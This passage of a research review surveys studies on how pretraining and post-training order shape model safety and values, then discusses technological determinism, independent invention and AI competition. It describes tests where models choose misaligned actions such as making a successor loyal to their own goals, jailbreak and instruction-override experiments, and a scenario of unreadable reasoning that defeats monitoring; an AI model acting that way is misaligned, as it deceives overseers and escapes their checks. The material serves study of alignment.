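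Whether a model's starting parameters have a lasting effect also depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained small image classifiers from starting parameters of different scales. With a basic method that made small adjustments, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the starting scale, although every version had learned its training images almost perfectly. Extending the training to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, a method that adapts the size of each adjustment, the gap was about 4 points, and a well-tuned version of the basic method eliminated it.

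Repeating training runs to check whether a result is due to chance takes a lot of compute when language models are large enough to be useful. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. Its pretraining experiments on 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every run, so the researchers used three random seeds only for their most important comparison. The effect had the same direction and roughly the same size across seeds, although it appeared in only two of the three when measured by word-for-word recall of text.

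### When safety data enters pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. They introduced it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, which they label 100%. Before that point, the model trained only on safe text. The safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful text with a special warning tag scattered through it.

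They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and again after a round of training on school maths problems. Such training often weakens a model's refusals, even though maths has nothing to do with safety. They generated text both with ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam, which keeps ten possible continuations going and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

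| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% (100% was least safe) | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimised for each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to start therefore depended on how the finished model would generate text. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it relies on the warning tag, and starting early gives the model all of pretraining to learn what the tag goes with. They also suggest that with ordinary sampling, a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. They have not tested either explanation.

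The 0% and 20% models come closest in this study to differing only in an early choice. They trained on different mixes for the first 120 billion tokens and on the same kind of mix for the remaining 480 billion, but still behaved differently at the end.

A later start also means less safety data, so this result does not prove that timing was the reason. The model that started 60% of the way through training had safety data in the mix for 240 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for the model that had it from the start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That is a good argument that more is not always better, but a moderate amount might be best regardless of when training introduces it.

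The study also doesn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance. For the error bands "over 5 seeds" in its charts, the team sampled five responses from each finished model, according to the appendix, rather than training five separate models. In a separate analysis of how clearly the models' internal activations distinguish safe from harmful text, the five seeds are for a small classifier that the team trained on those activations. Neither analysis repeats pretraining, which took about a week on 32 high-end chips for each model. A small gap between the 20% and 60% models could easily disappear or reverse in a second pretraining run.

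Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, dealt with the first problem by holding the amount fixed. They wrote a constitution, or list of values, and had a separate model write short first-person comments applying it to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only during midtraining. Both then had identical post-training.

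Training with comments from the start produced a model that followed the constitution more closely. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training had never targeted, where late comments brought no improvement. When dilemmas set one value against another, the early model favoured truthfulness and justice, while the late model and models trained without comments favoured learning and creativity. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

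The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was 19 points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining. If longer training erased early effects, the gap should have shrunk. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the pairs differ in both model size and amount of data.

Every model in this experiment that was trained on the comments from the start continued to receive them for the rest of training, so the benefit may come from spreading the lessons across many kinds of text rather than from introducing them early.

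### Text about how AI systems behave

Language models train on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive or defy their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, varying only the text about AI. They added synthetic articles, papers and stories to some models' data, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well or badly. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

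In each test situation, the model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. When models were tested after post-training, the prompt also described them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

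| Added text | When | Tokens added | Misaligned before post-training | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 42% |
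| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 43% |

Adding text about aligned AI, at about 1% of the training data, reduced the rate of misaligned choices after post-training by 25 percentage points. The team had written the synthetic documents around the same scenarios as the main test questions, so some of the gain might have been close to memorisation. But on a second set of questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 31% to 7%. Removing text about AI from the data helped much less, leaving the rate on the main questions at 28%.

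Adding this text mattered a great deal, but it did not have to happen early. Adding half a billion tokens of it at the very end of training gave the same 9% as spreading eleven times as much throughout. A developer who skipped the text at the start could still add it near the end, at least for the behaviour that this test measures.

The results for models trained on added text about misaligned AI are harder to explain. A model trained on this text throughout chose badly slightly more often than the baseline before post-training, but much less often afterwards (21% against 34%). Models given the text only late in training stayed worse than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to identify and suppress, which would fit earlier work on toxic text. However, the first model's rate of bad choices had already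 dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on the bad examples, and they have no clear explanation for that.

Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of chip time to train, and the team trained each one once. Their margins of error account for how the questions were worded but not for variation between training runs. A 25-point effect is unlikely to be luck. The reversal is less certain, although the same model also finished below the baseline on the second set of questions, at 14% against 31%.

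It is unclear how these results fit with those of Minder and colleagues, who found that late training hardly changed their model's choices in dilemmas. Late text may be enough to teach a model how to act in the situations it describes, while a general ordering of values may need more varied exposure. The late text also worked on the second set of questions, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But those questions were still about AI safety, and the two studies used different models, documents and tests. Giving the same model both kinds of text, early and late, could settle the question.

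### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models' opinions changed during post-training. They trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and, at many points during training, asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

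After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the WildChat conversations, one Llama model became 38 points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of that change came in the first 9% of the training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer. Much of this difference can be explained by the data, since 72% of the WildChat examples that touched on the test topics were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers generally choose these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they may not notice that this early choice also affects the models' stance on such topics.

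Preference optimisation then changed the model's opinions much less. On most topics, the opinions from SFT remained, but one method made the model 27 points more supportive on climate change, so the paper's description of the effect as minimal is slightly too strong.

They survived largely because the later data did not conflict with them. In the standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed in style. So Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With this dataset, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the model 53 points more supportive when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers opposed the position, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it. Another method, PPO, barely moved the model in either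 direction, because it penalises departures from the model that SFT produced.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar finding in a far larger system, Google DeepMind's Gemini. Most of the model's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other models or future versions of Gemini. Knowing which stage a trait comes from may not make it easy to remove. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly badly.

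None of this shows whether SFT has more influence because it comes first or because of how it works. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the later stages. They always began with SFT, since a model has to learn the answer format, and then applied DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and rewards the better ones.

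Their data came from American opinion surveys. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, they kept only the questions on which the two majorities disagreed. They then made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group ranged from 0% to 100%. If a model gives the first group's answer n₁ times and the second group's n₂ times, its agreement score is n₁/(n₁ + n₂). A model trained on 70% Democratic answers that scores 0.9 has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

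Every sequence amplified imbalances on questions that the training covered. DPO followed by GRPO amplified them least, while GRPO followed by DPO amplified them strongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters. They suggest this is because DPO makes a model so confident that the answers GRPO then samples are mostly the same, which leaves little difference to reward.

A simpler explanation may be that most of the difference comes from which method was used last. Only the last stage in this comparison used unbalanced data, so reversing the order also changed which method was applied to that data. When used last, DPO amplified the imbalance strongly and GRPO relatively little, even when the other method had not come before.

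A second experiment is better evidence of a lasting early effect, though whether the effect lasted depended on the method later used to correct it. The team used SFT to give Llama models political leanings of different strengths, then tried to remove them with further training. A second round of SFT worked from any starting point, as long as its data was roughly balanced. With DPO, balanced data left models near their original leaning, and canceling a strong leaning took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix of data.

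### Differences that appear only in later training

Developers usually test a model's behaviour to decide whether it is ready for the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show that these tests can miss an effect of earlier training. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, then gave all six the same post-training.

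After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web text scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Direct preference optimization on ordinary preference data then weakened refusals in both, by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues repeated post-training with three seeds, and the 8.2-point difference varied by only about 0.9 points. They found a similar difference with reinforcement learning and in a second family of models.

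They also trained two copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The safety text gave protection only if it came last, so here the effect of the earlier choice faded. The effect also depended on how much text the model had already seen. The same 500 million tokens did almost nothing in a model that had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

Liu and colleagues also found hidden differences when they tried to push finished models toward the opposing group's answers, for example by telling them to disregard earlier instructions. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of questions, those that had already leaned Democratic switched on 14%, and those that had leaned Republican switched on 2%. A clear early leaning therefore made a model harder to sway, even when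 later training had reversed that leaning.

These reversed models were fragile in another way. When the researchers scaled back the parameter changes from the last stage, the models that had started out Republican switched their answers on 59% of questions, compared with 1% for those that had been Democratic throughout. This is roughly what one would expect, since undoing the step that reversed a leaning should bring it back, but it does mean that the first preference had not disappeared.

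Early training can also affect how well a model learns later. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a small model in two ways before training it to match a larger one on maths and science problems. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy to 38.5%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% while it learned from the larger model. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helped less at first, but that version reached 35.4% when trained with the same larger model. Comparing the two versions before the last stage would therefore have favoured the one that ended up less accurate.

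### Which effects last, fade or reverse

The table sorts the clearest results by what happened to an early difference in later training.

| | Early difference | Later training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted | Aligned-AI text (Tice and colleagues) | Identical post-training | Gap to the baseline went from 36 points to 25 |
| Lasted | Comments from the start, not only in midtraining (Minder and colleagues) | Identical post-training | 19 points better on dilemmas |
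| Lasted | Opinions from SFT (Bhatia and colleagues) | Standard preference data | Mostly unchanged |
| Faded | Random seed (Fehlauer and colleagues) | Rest of pretraining | Larger models partly converged |
| Faded | Safety text (Lu and colleagues) | 500 million tokens of web text | Protection disappeared |
| Faded | Political leaning from SFT (Liu and colleagues) | Second round of SFT on balanced data | Roughly equal agreement |
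| Reversed | Misaligned-AI text throughout (Tice and colleagues) | Identical post-training | From 6 points worse than the baseline to 13 better |
| Reversed | Reinforcement learning before copying a teacher (Acikgoz and colleagues) | Training to match the teacher | From ahead of the SFT version to behind it |

Later training seems to explain more of this pattern than how early the first step was. Opinions from SFT lasted when the preference data hardly touched on them, but changed at least partly when the data addressed them. Even the lasting effects depended partly on later stages. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their comments shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character that the comments had established.

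Repetition probably helps as well. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that when a model learned to reflect on safety only in post-training, further fine-tuning quickly erased the behavior. A model that had learned it in pretraining too retained it better. But the second model also had more training on the behavior, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate, as in the work of Sam and colleagues.

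"Lasted" in the table means that an effect survived one or two further stages of training. Nobody has shown that it would survive everything a company might do to a model over several years. In most of these cases, a developer who wanted to remove the effect could try much harder than the researchers did.

### How far the results extend

Apart from Gemini, the finished language models that these experiments compare have at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether early differences would matter more or less in larger ones. The work on random seeds suggests that larger models lose more of their early differences, while Minder and colleagues found an early advantage that grew with scale. Both could be right, because they studied different kinds of early difference, but neither result is a safe basis for predicting what happens in a leading model.

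The tests are also simple. Tice and colleagues measured which of two listed actions a model picks, because their models could not manage long tasks with tools. They note that their results show what a model tends to do, not what it could carry out. Lu and colleagues counted refusals mainly by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", although a separate classifier agreed with this method at least 97% of the time. Most of the post-training was also simpler than what large companies use. For instance, Tice and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, which might weaken or strengthen the effects of pretraining.

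The experiments deliberately keep every later stage the same. At a real company, engineers who find a bad trait in testing can change the SFT data, add corrective text or start again, so an early mistake may matter less in practice than in the experiments. It could matter more if nobody notices it, or if it spreads to other models. Liu and colleagues had models with political leanings answer ordinary questions, including maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

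Retraining a model also doesn't show how the company that built it, its competitors or its customers would have acted. Simulated societies of AI agents add some interaction between models, but they leave out the businesses too. Suppose a company leaves text about aligned AI out of its training data and its model turns out worse. An experiment can estimate how much worse, but not whether customers would have moved to a rival's model, whether the rival had made the same omission, or whether a regulator would have stepped in. Researchers also have only a handful of leading developers to compare, far fewer than the number of models a laboratory can train.

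## Independent invention, copying and competitive pressure

One company's decision may make little difference in the long run if several companies are close to the same idea, or if all of them must adopt whatever works best. The argument that much of AI's course would be the same regardless of individual decisions rests mainly on these two possibilities. Technological determinism is the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and drives changes in society.

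### How competition can take a choice away

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on this question and described his answer in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger as a result, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to its rival. Leaders who see the threat coming often adopt the technology in advance, so the pressure works without constant wars or bankruptcies. An older argument against determinism held that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

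His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who largely turned away from firearms and foreign trade for over 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open its ports. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan's choice lasted for generations, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Being an island helped, and a country with powerful neighbours across a land border would probably have had much less time.

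Dafoe noticed that scholars who study history close up usually conclude that individual decisions matter, while those who study long periods find trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right, just as wind causes the ripples on the sea and the Moon causes the tides. People's ideas and characters can decide what one company builds over a few years, but over decades, competition among many countries removes the options that put those who choose them at too great a disadvantage. Dafoe joined DeepMind partly because he believes that a few people's ideas and judgement matter a great deal at pivotal moments.

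Competitive pressure acts only on features that affect who wins. If two designs are about equally useful, competition gives nobody a reason to abandon either. It also favours whatever gives its adopter an advantage, even if it is bad for everyone else.

### The Mechanize essay and its critics

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that, whatever people choose now, much the same technologies will appear in much the same order and form. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make their evidence wrong.

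Some of the evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Other evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money and tax officials. For AI, Barnett and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

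They concede that people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes. A country can replace nuclear power with gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so they spread despite efforts to stop them. Human cloning is an apparent counterexample, which they explain by saying that its benefits would take decades to appear. Because AI offers large advantages quickly, they conclude that no country can forgo it for long and that machines will eventually do nearly all human jobs.

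Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the history. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs instead of hitching them to carts. Drago argues that societies either choose which technologies to pursue or often miss the best one. The comparison with Spain also leaves out large differences, such as Spain's ocean-going ships and guns, which helped decide who conquered whom. Although a lag of a few centuries is short in the history of farming, it is a large disadvantage in a war.

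A determinist can always answer that carts reached Mexico in the end. Drago objects that this answer makes determinism unfalsifiable, since any technology that hasn't arrived may still arrive. He is right, and the remedy is to replace "someone would have built this eventually" with a dated claim, such as "another company would have built this by the end of 2025", which can be falsified even if the evidence has to be indirect.

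Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. This damages Mechanize's argument less than he suggests, because renewable electricity is a close substitute for electricity from coal. The main disagreement is whether AI that helps people work can be a close substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues think it can't, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago expects workers to pay heavily for tools that keep them employable. He adds that this market will shrink once enough people have lost their incomes, so these tools may need to arrive before mass automation. The argument depends on how the costs of the two kinds of AI would compare, but neither side estimates this.

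Drago also lists decisions that sped AI up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the design secret. Donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago says that such choices brought general AI decades closer. They probably did bring it closer, but "decades" is right only if nobody else would have done anything similar in that time, and he doesn't show that.

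The Mechanize argument also assumes that people will coordinate as badly as they have so far. Countries did build nuclear weapons, but they hold far fewer than at the peak of the Cold War and have not used one in war since 1945. Competition may determine whether people build a technology but not what they then do with it.

### Turning the argument into a rate

Much of this dispute is about how long it would have taken someone else to make the same discovery. Suppose that independent discoverers appear at random, at an average rate of λ per year. If we remove the first one, the average wait for the next is 1/λ years, and the chance that the next appears within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

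| Discoverers per year (λ) | Average delay | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 2% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 6 months | 86% | Over 99.9% |

These delays determine contingency (Con), the share of an outcome's duration that is due to a choice. Suppose people will use a technology for 20 years, until something better replaces it on a fixed date. At λ = 2, its first inventor adds half a year of use, so Con is 0.5/20, or 0.025. At λ = 0.1, the inventor adds 8.6 years on average, so Con is 0.43. The average is less than ten years because nobody would use the technology after its replacement arrives.

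The rate of independent discovery, λ, depends on how many teams are trying. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) warned funders who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication" that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well, and that funding a single team per problem could mean they are no longer inevitable. If ten other teams are working on a problem and each would solve it at a rate of 0.2 per year, λ is 2 and the average delay is half a year. With two such teams, λ is 0.4 and the average delay is two and a half years. So whether an AI advance is convergent may depend on earlier choices, such as those that affect how many companies can afford to train a leading model.

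The rate can also change over time. Dafoe notes that the basic ideas behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing power was too expensive. He also thinks the breakthroughs could not have come much later, since any PhD student can experiment once computing is cheap. Suppose λ is 0.1 per year for five years and then jumps to 2 when the hardware improves. Removing the first discoverer at the start then delays the discovery by 4.2 years on average, compared with ten if λ had stayed at 0.1. People who are ahead of their time can therefore change the date of a discovery by years, but by fewer years if hardware soon gets cheaper.

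### What the lists of multiple inventions can support

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time, now called "multiples". They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton later proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need special explanation, partly because many potential multiples leave no trace. For example, *What Technology Wants* quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who sometimes dropped a set of questions when he saw other people starting on them.

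We can't determine λ from these lists because they contain only successes. Merton wrote that we hear about the scientists who made a discovery, but usually not about how many others worked on the same problem and failed. The lists also omit discoveries that somebody could have made but nobody did.

The psychologist Dean Simonton tried to avoid the problem by using the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur 0, 1, 2 or more times. For instance, if possible discoveries have one successful discoverer each on average, 37% have none, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more. He reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that this distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per entry in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely and that scientific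 progress is therefore largely indeterminate. In a later analysis of 579 multiples, chance explained the data better than genius or the spirit of the age.

*What Technology Wants* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Simonton's work. It argues that if chance determines who finds what, the inventors are interchangeable and the inventions were coming anyway. We can't tell from the data which reading is right, because nobody can count the discoveries that were missed. Simonton estimated their number by extending the curve to a part of the distribution that the lists don't cover.

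A better approach is to take a full set of discoveries and count how many had more than one discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) reviews several such attempts. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their results in one database, separate teams were working on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that the chance of someone else making the same discovery is about 2.5% per project. US patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, around 0.02%. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. Most papers and patents may therefore be quite contingent.

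But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

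*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* finds that 105 of 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 had more than one inventor, if workable descriptions and serious but failed attempts count. In 72 cases, or 38%, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. These rates are much higher than Clancy's, as expected for a list of famous inventions. They still fall well short of showing that every major invention had a backup, although a second inventor might have started work if the first had not succeeded.

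All of these counts depend on how broadly the invention is described. According to *What Technology Wants*, at least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in shape, filament and voltage. The inventors converged on the electric light bulb, but not on Edison's particular design. During the Second World War, six teams separately worked out a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, using different notation and assumptions. Four teams treated the result as mere theory, two put it to practical use, and one of those two went on to make the bomb. The formula would have existed without any one of these teams, but what people did with it varied a great deal.

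*Progression of the Inevitable* acknowledges that proving an invention was inevitable would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Scientific communities that lose contact with each other are a rough substitute. Clancy describes how research topics in the two camps of the First World War diverged while the fighting disrupted communication. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. His case is evidence against rapid rediscovery, at least of the details, though the two sides may have matched more closely on the most important results.

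### Matching a rival is not the same as independent discovery

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. In January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published the weights of its finished model, R1.

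Four months is not a reliable estimate of the average delay if OpenAI had never built o1, for two reasons. First, even if DeepSeek had known nothing about o1, a single wait of that length is compatible with an average delay of anything from five weeks to 14 years, at 95% confidence.

Second, DeepSeek knew about o1. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and gave few details of its training, but every competitor could learn from the announcement that this kind of training worked. Researchers who copy an idea already know it can work, and can more easily persuade managers to fund it. A rival therefore probably takes less time to catch up than it would have taken to develop the idea alone.

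The same difficulty affects the historical lists. Thomas Hancock has a claim to have invented vulcanised rubber alongside Charles Goodyear, but he apparently started work on it only after examining a sample of Goodyear's product. Kang and Bekkers (2022) expect many parallel inventions among the more than half a million US patent applications filed each year, and ask how many of those inventions are independent.

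Work that began before the first announcement is better evidence of independent invention. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, as part of a project on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Without OpenAI, some other company would probably have released a reasoning model within a year or two. This is an informal judgement about reasoning models in general, not about how they show their reasoning to users or what they can do safely.

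A copier may also know that something is possible and still be unable to make it. For centuries, buyers west of China could handle Chinese silk but not produce it, because they lacked silkworms and the knowledge of how to raise them. The scarce input in AI is computing power, which is why governments restrict exports of advanced chips.

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by some months, and Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, are rarely more than a year behind. This lag is a good measure of how long only a few companies will have a given capability. It is a poor guide to what would exist if the leading companies had never started, because developers of open models learn from the leaders by reading their papers, using their products and sometimes training on their models' outputs.

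### What research on human feedback changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers people prefer. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn language models into useful assistants. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe suggested that without any investment in AI safety, the technique might have arrived about two years later. Companies can't sell assistants that ignore instructions, so someone would have had to find a way to make models follow them.

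An average delay of two years corresponds to a λ of 0.5, which would give a 39% chance of rediscovery within one year and 92% within five. But Dafoe was offering a rough guess in conversation and did not base it on a count of the other teams that might have done the work.

If he is right, RLHF was convergent and the researchers mainly changed when it arrived. Whether this made AI safer depends on what else they brought forward. If useful chatbots had to wait for RLHF, then developing RLHF earlier also brought chatbots earlier, and society gained no extra time to prepare for them. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, noted that critics can go further and say safety researchers wasted their time or even made things worse by speeding AI up.

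Dafoe still considers safety research a very good investment, but he thinks researchers should look for work that the market would not do in time. He compares it to inventing the seat belt before the car. A company has little commercial reason to study whether a future model could hide its real aims until some model does so, and by then the research may be late. Suppose the market would discover a safety technique at a constant rate of 0.5 per year. If people will need the technique in one year, there is a 61% chance that it won't exist by then without extra effort. If they will need it in ten years, the chance is under 1%. The average wait for the market to discover it is two years in both cases, so a researcher can't judge from that average alone whether the work is worth doing.

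### The same capabilities with different habits

In one hypothetical history, nobody takes advanced AI seriously in the 2000s and 2010s, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still build language models, because the technology is useful for translation and search, but they do so later and sell them as ordinary office software. Investors see no reason to spend billions on larger versions. Meanwhile chips keep improving, so when companies finally notice that larger models work better, they can scale up much faster than they did in reality. By about 2027, their models are roughly as capable as those in the real world.

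Many other things could be different. In this history, companies treat harmful output as the customer's problem and study human preferences mainly to reduce complaints. When an AI agent causes an accident, they add a monitoring dashboard. Hardly anyone looks for signs of deception in models, because no research field was ever devoted to it. Because of the late start, governments also have less time between the first impressive systems and the dangerous ones.

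This is a story, and it would be easy to write another in which early accidents lead to stricter laws than we have. It illustrates why evidence that capabilities converge isn't evidence that the habits and institutions around them do too. Printing is a partial historical parallel. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China than in Europe, partly because Chinese writing needs thousands of characters.

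### Whether readable reasoning would survive a cheaper alternative

A developer could have a model reason by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing out its reasoning in words. Each list can carry more information than a word, so the design might be cheaper or more capable, but people could no longer read the steps.

Dafoe's mechanism implies that the outcome depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose a task costs $10 with readable reasoning and $8 without it. A hospital might pay the extra $2 for an answer it can check, while a company that generates advertisements might not. Both designs could then survive in different parts of the market. If the unreadable version cost $1, far fewer customers would pay for the readable one, and a developer that offered only the readable version could lose most of its business.

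Developers benefit from keeping models' reasoning readable because it helps them find bugs and catch models that cheat on tests. But they don't receive the whole benefit. If readable reasoning prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects are not their customers. Competition is therefore likely to make developers give up readability for smaller savings than the public would accept. A law requiring readable reasoning from every developer in a market would remove the competitive disadvantage within that market, but companies elsewhere could still switch to unreadable reasoning.

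It also matters whether the outcome in question is one developer switching to unreadable reasoning or all of them switching. If six leading developers each had an independent 20% chance of switching in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 74%, and the chance that all six did would be less than 0.01%. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a developer that switched and gained customers would put pressure on the other five. The first switch would reveal little about whether readable reasoning can last, and the responses of the second and third developers would reveal much more.

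Early choices could influence this contest by raising the cost of switching. Dafoe uses the term "technological momentum" for the way sunk investments keep a system going, as when a city built around cars is hard to make walkable. If developers build their safety tests and monitoring tools around readable text, and regulators write rules that rely on it, abandoning it becomes more expensive. If, for example, those tools save a developer 15% of its costs, that would outweigh a 10% saving from unreadable reasoning but not a 50% one. Investing in the tools now would therefore make a lasting difference only if unreadable reasoning turns out to be moderately cheaper.

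A developer could measure part of this by training two versions of the same model, one with readable reasoning and one without, and comparing their running costs at equal ability. It could also offer both versions at different prices to find out how much customers care.

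## Tracing the effect of single decisions in history

On September 29, 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Nobody can rerun that day to see what would have happened had he signed it, and average rates of rediscovery are little help in studying a single decision by one person. But the decision left a record of drafts, votes, messages and later laws, and historians and political scientists have methods for using such a record to judge whether a decision mattered.

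### What makes a counterfactual sound

Anyone who says that a decision mattered is also claiming something about what would have happened otherwise. Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (first published in 1996), proposed six criteria for such claims:

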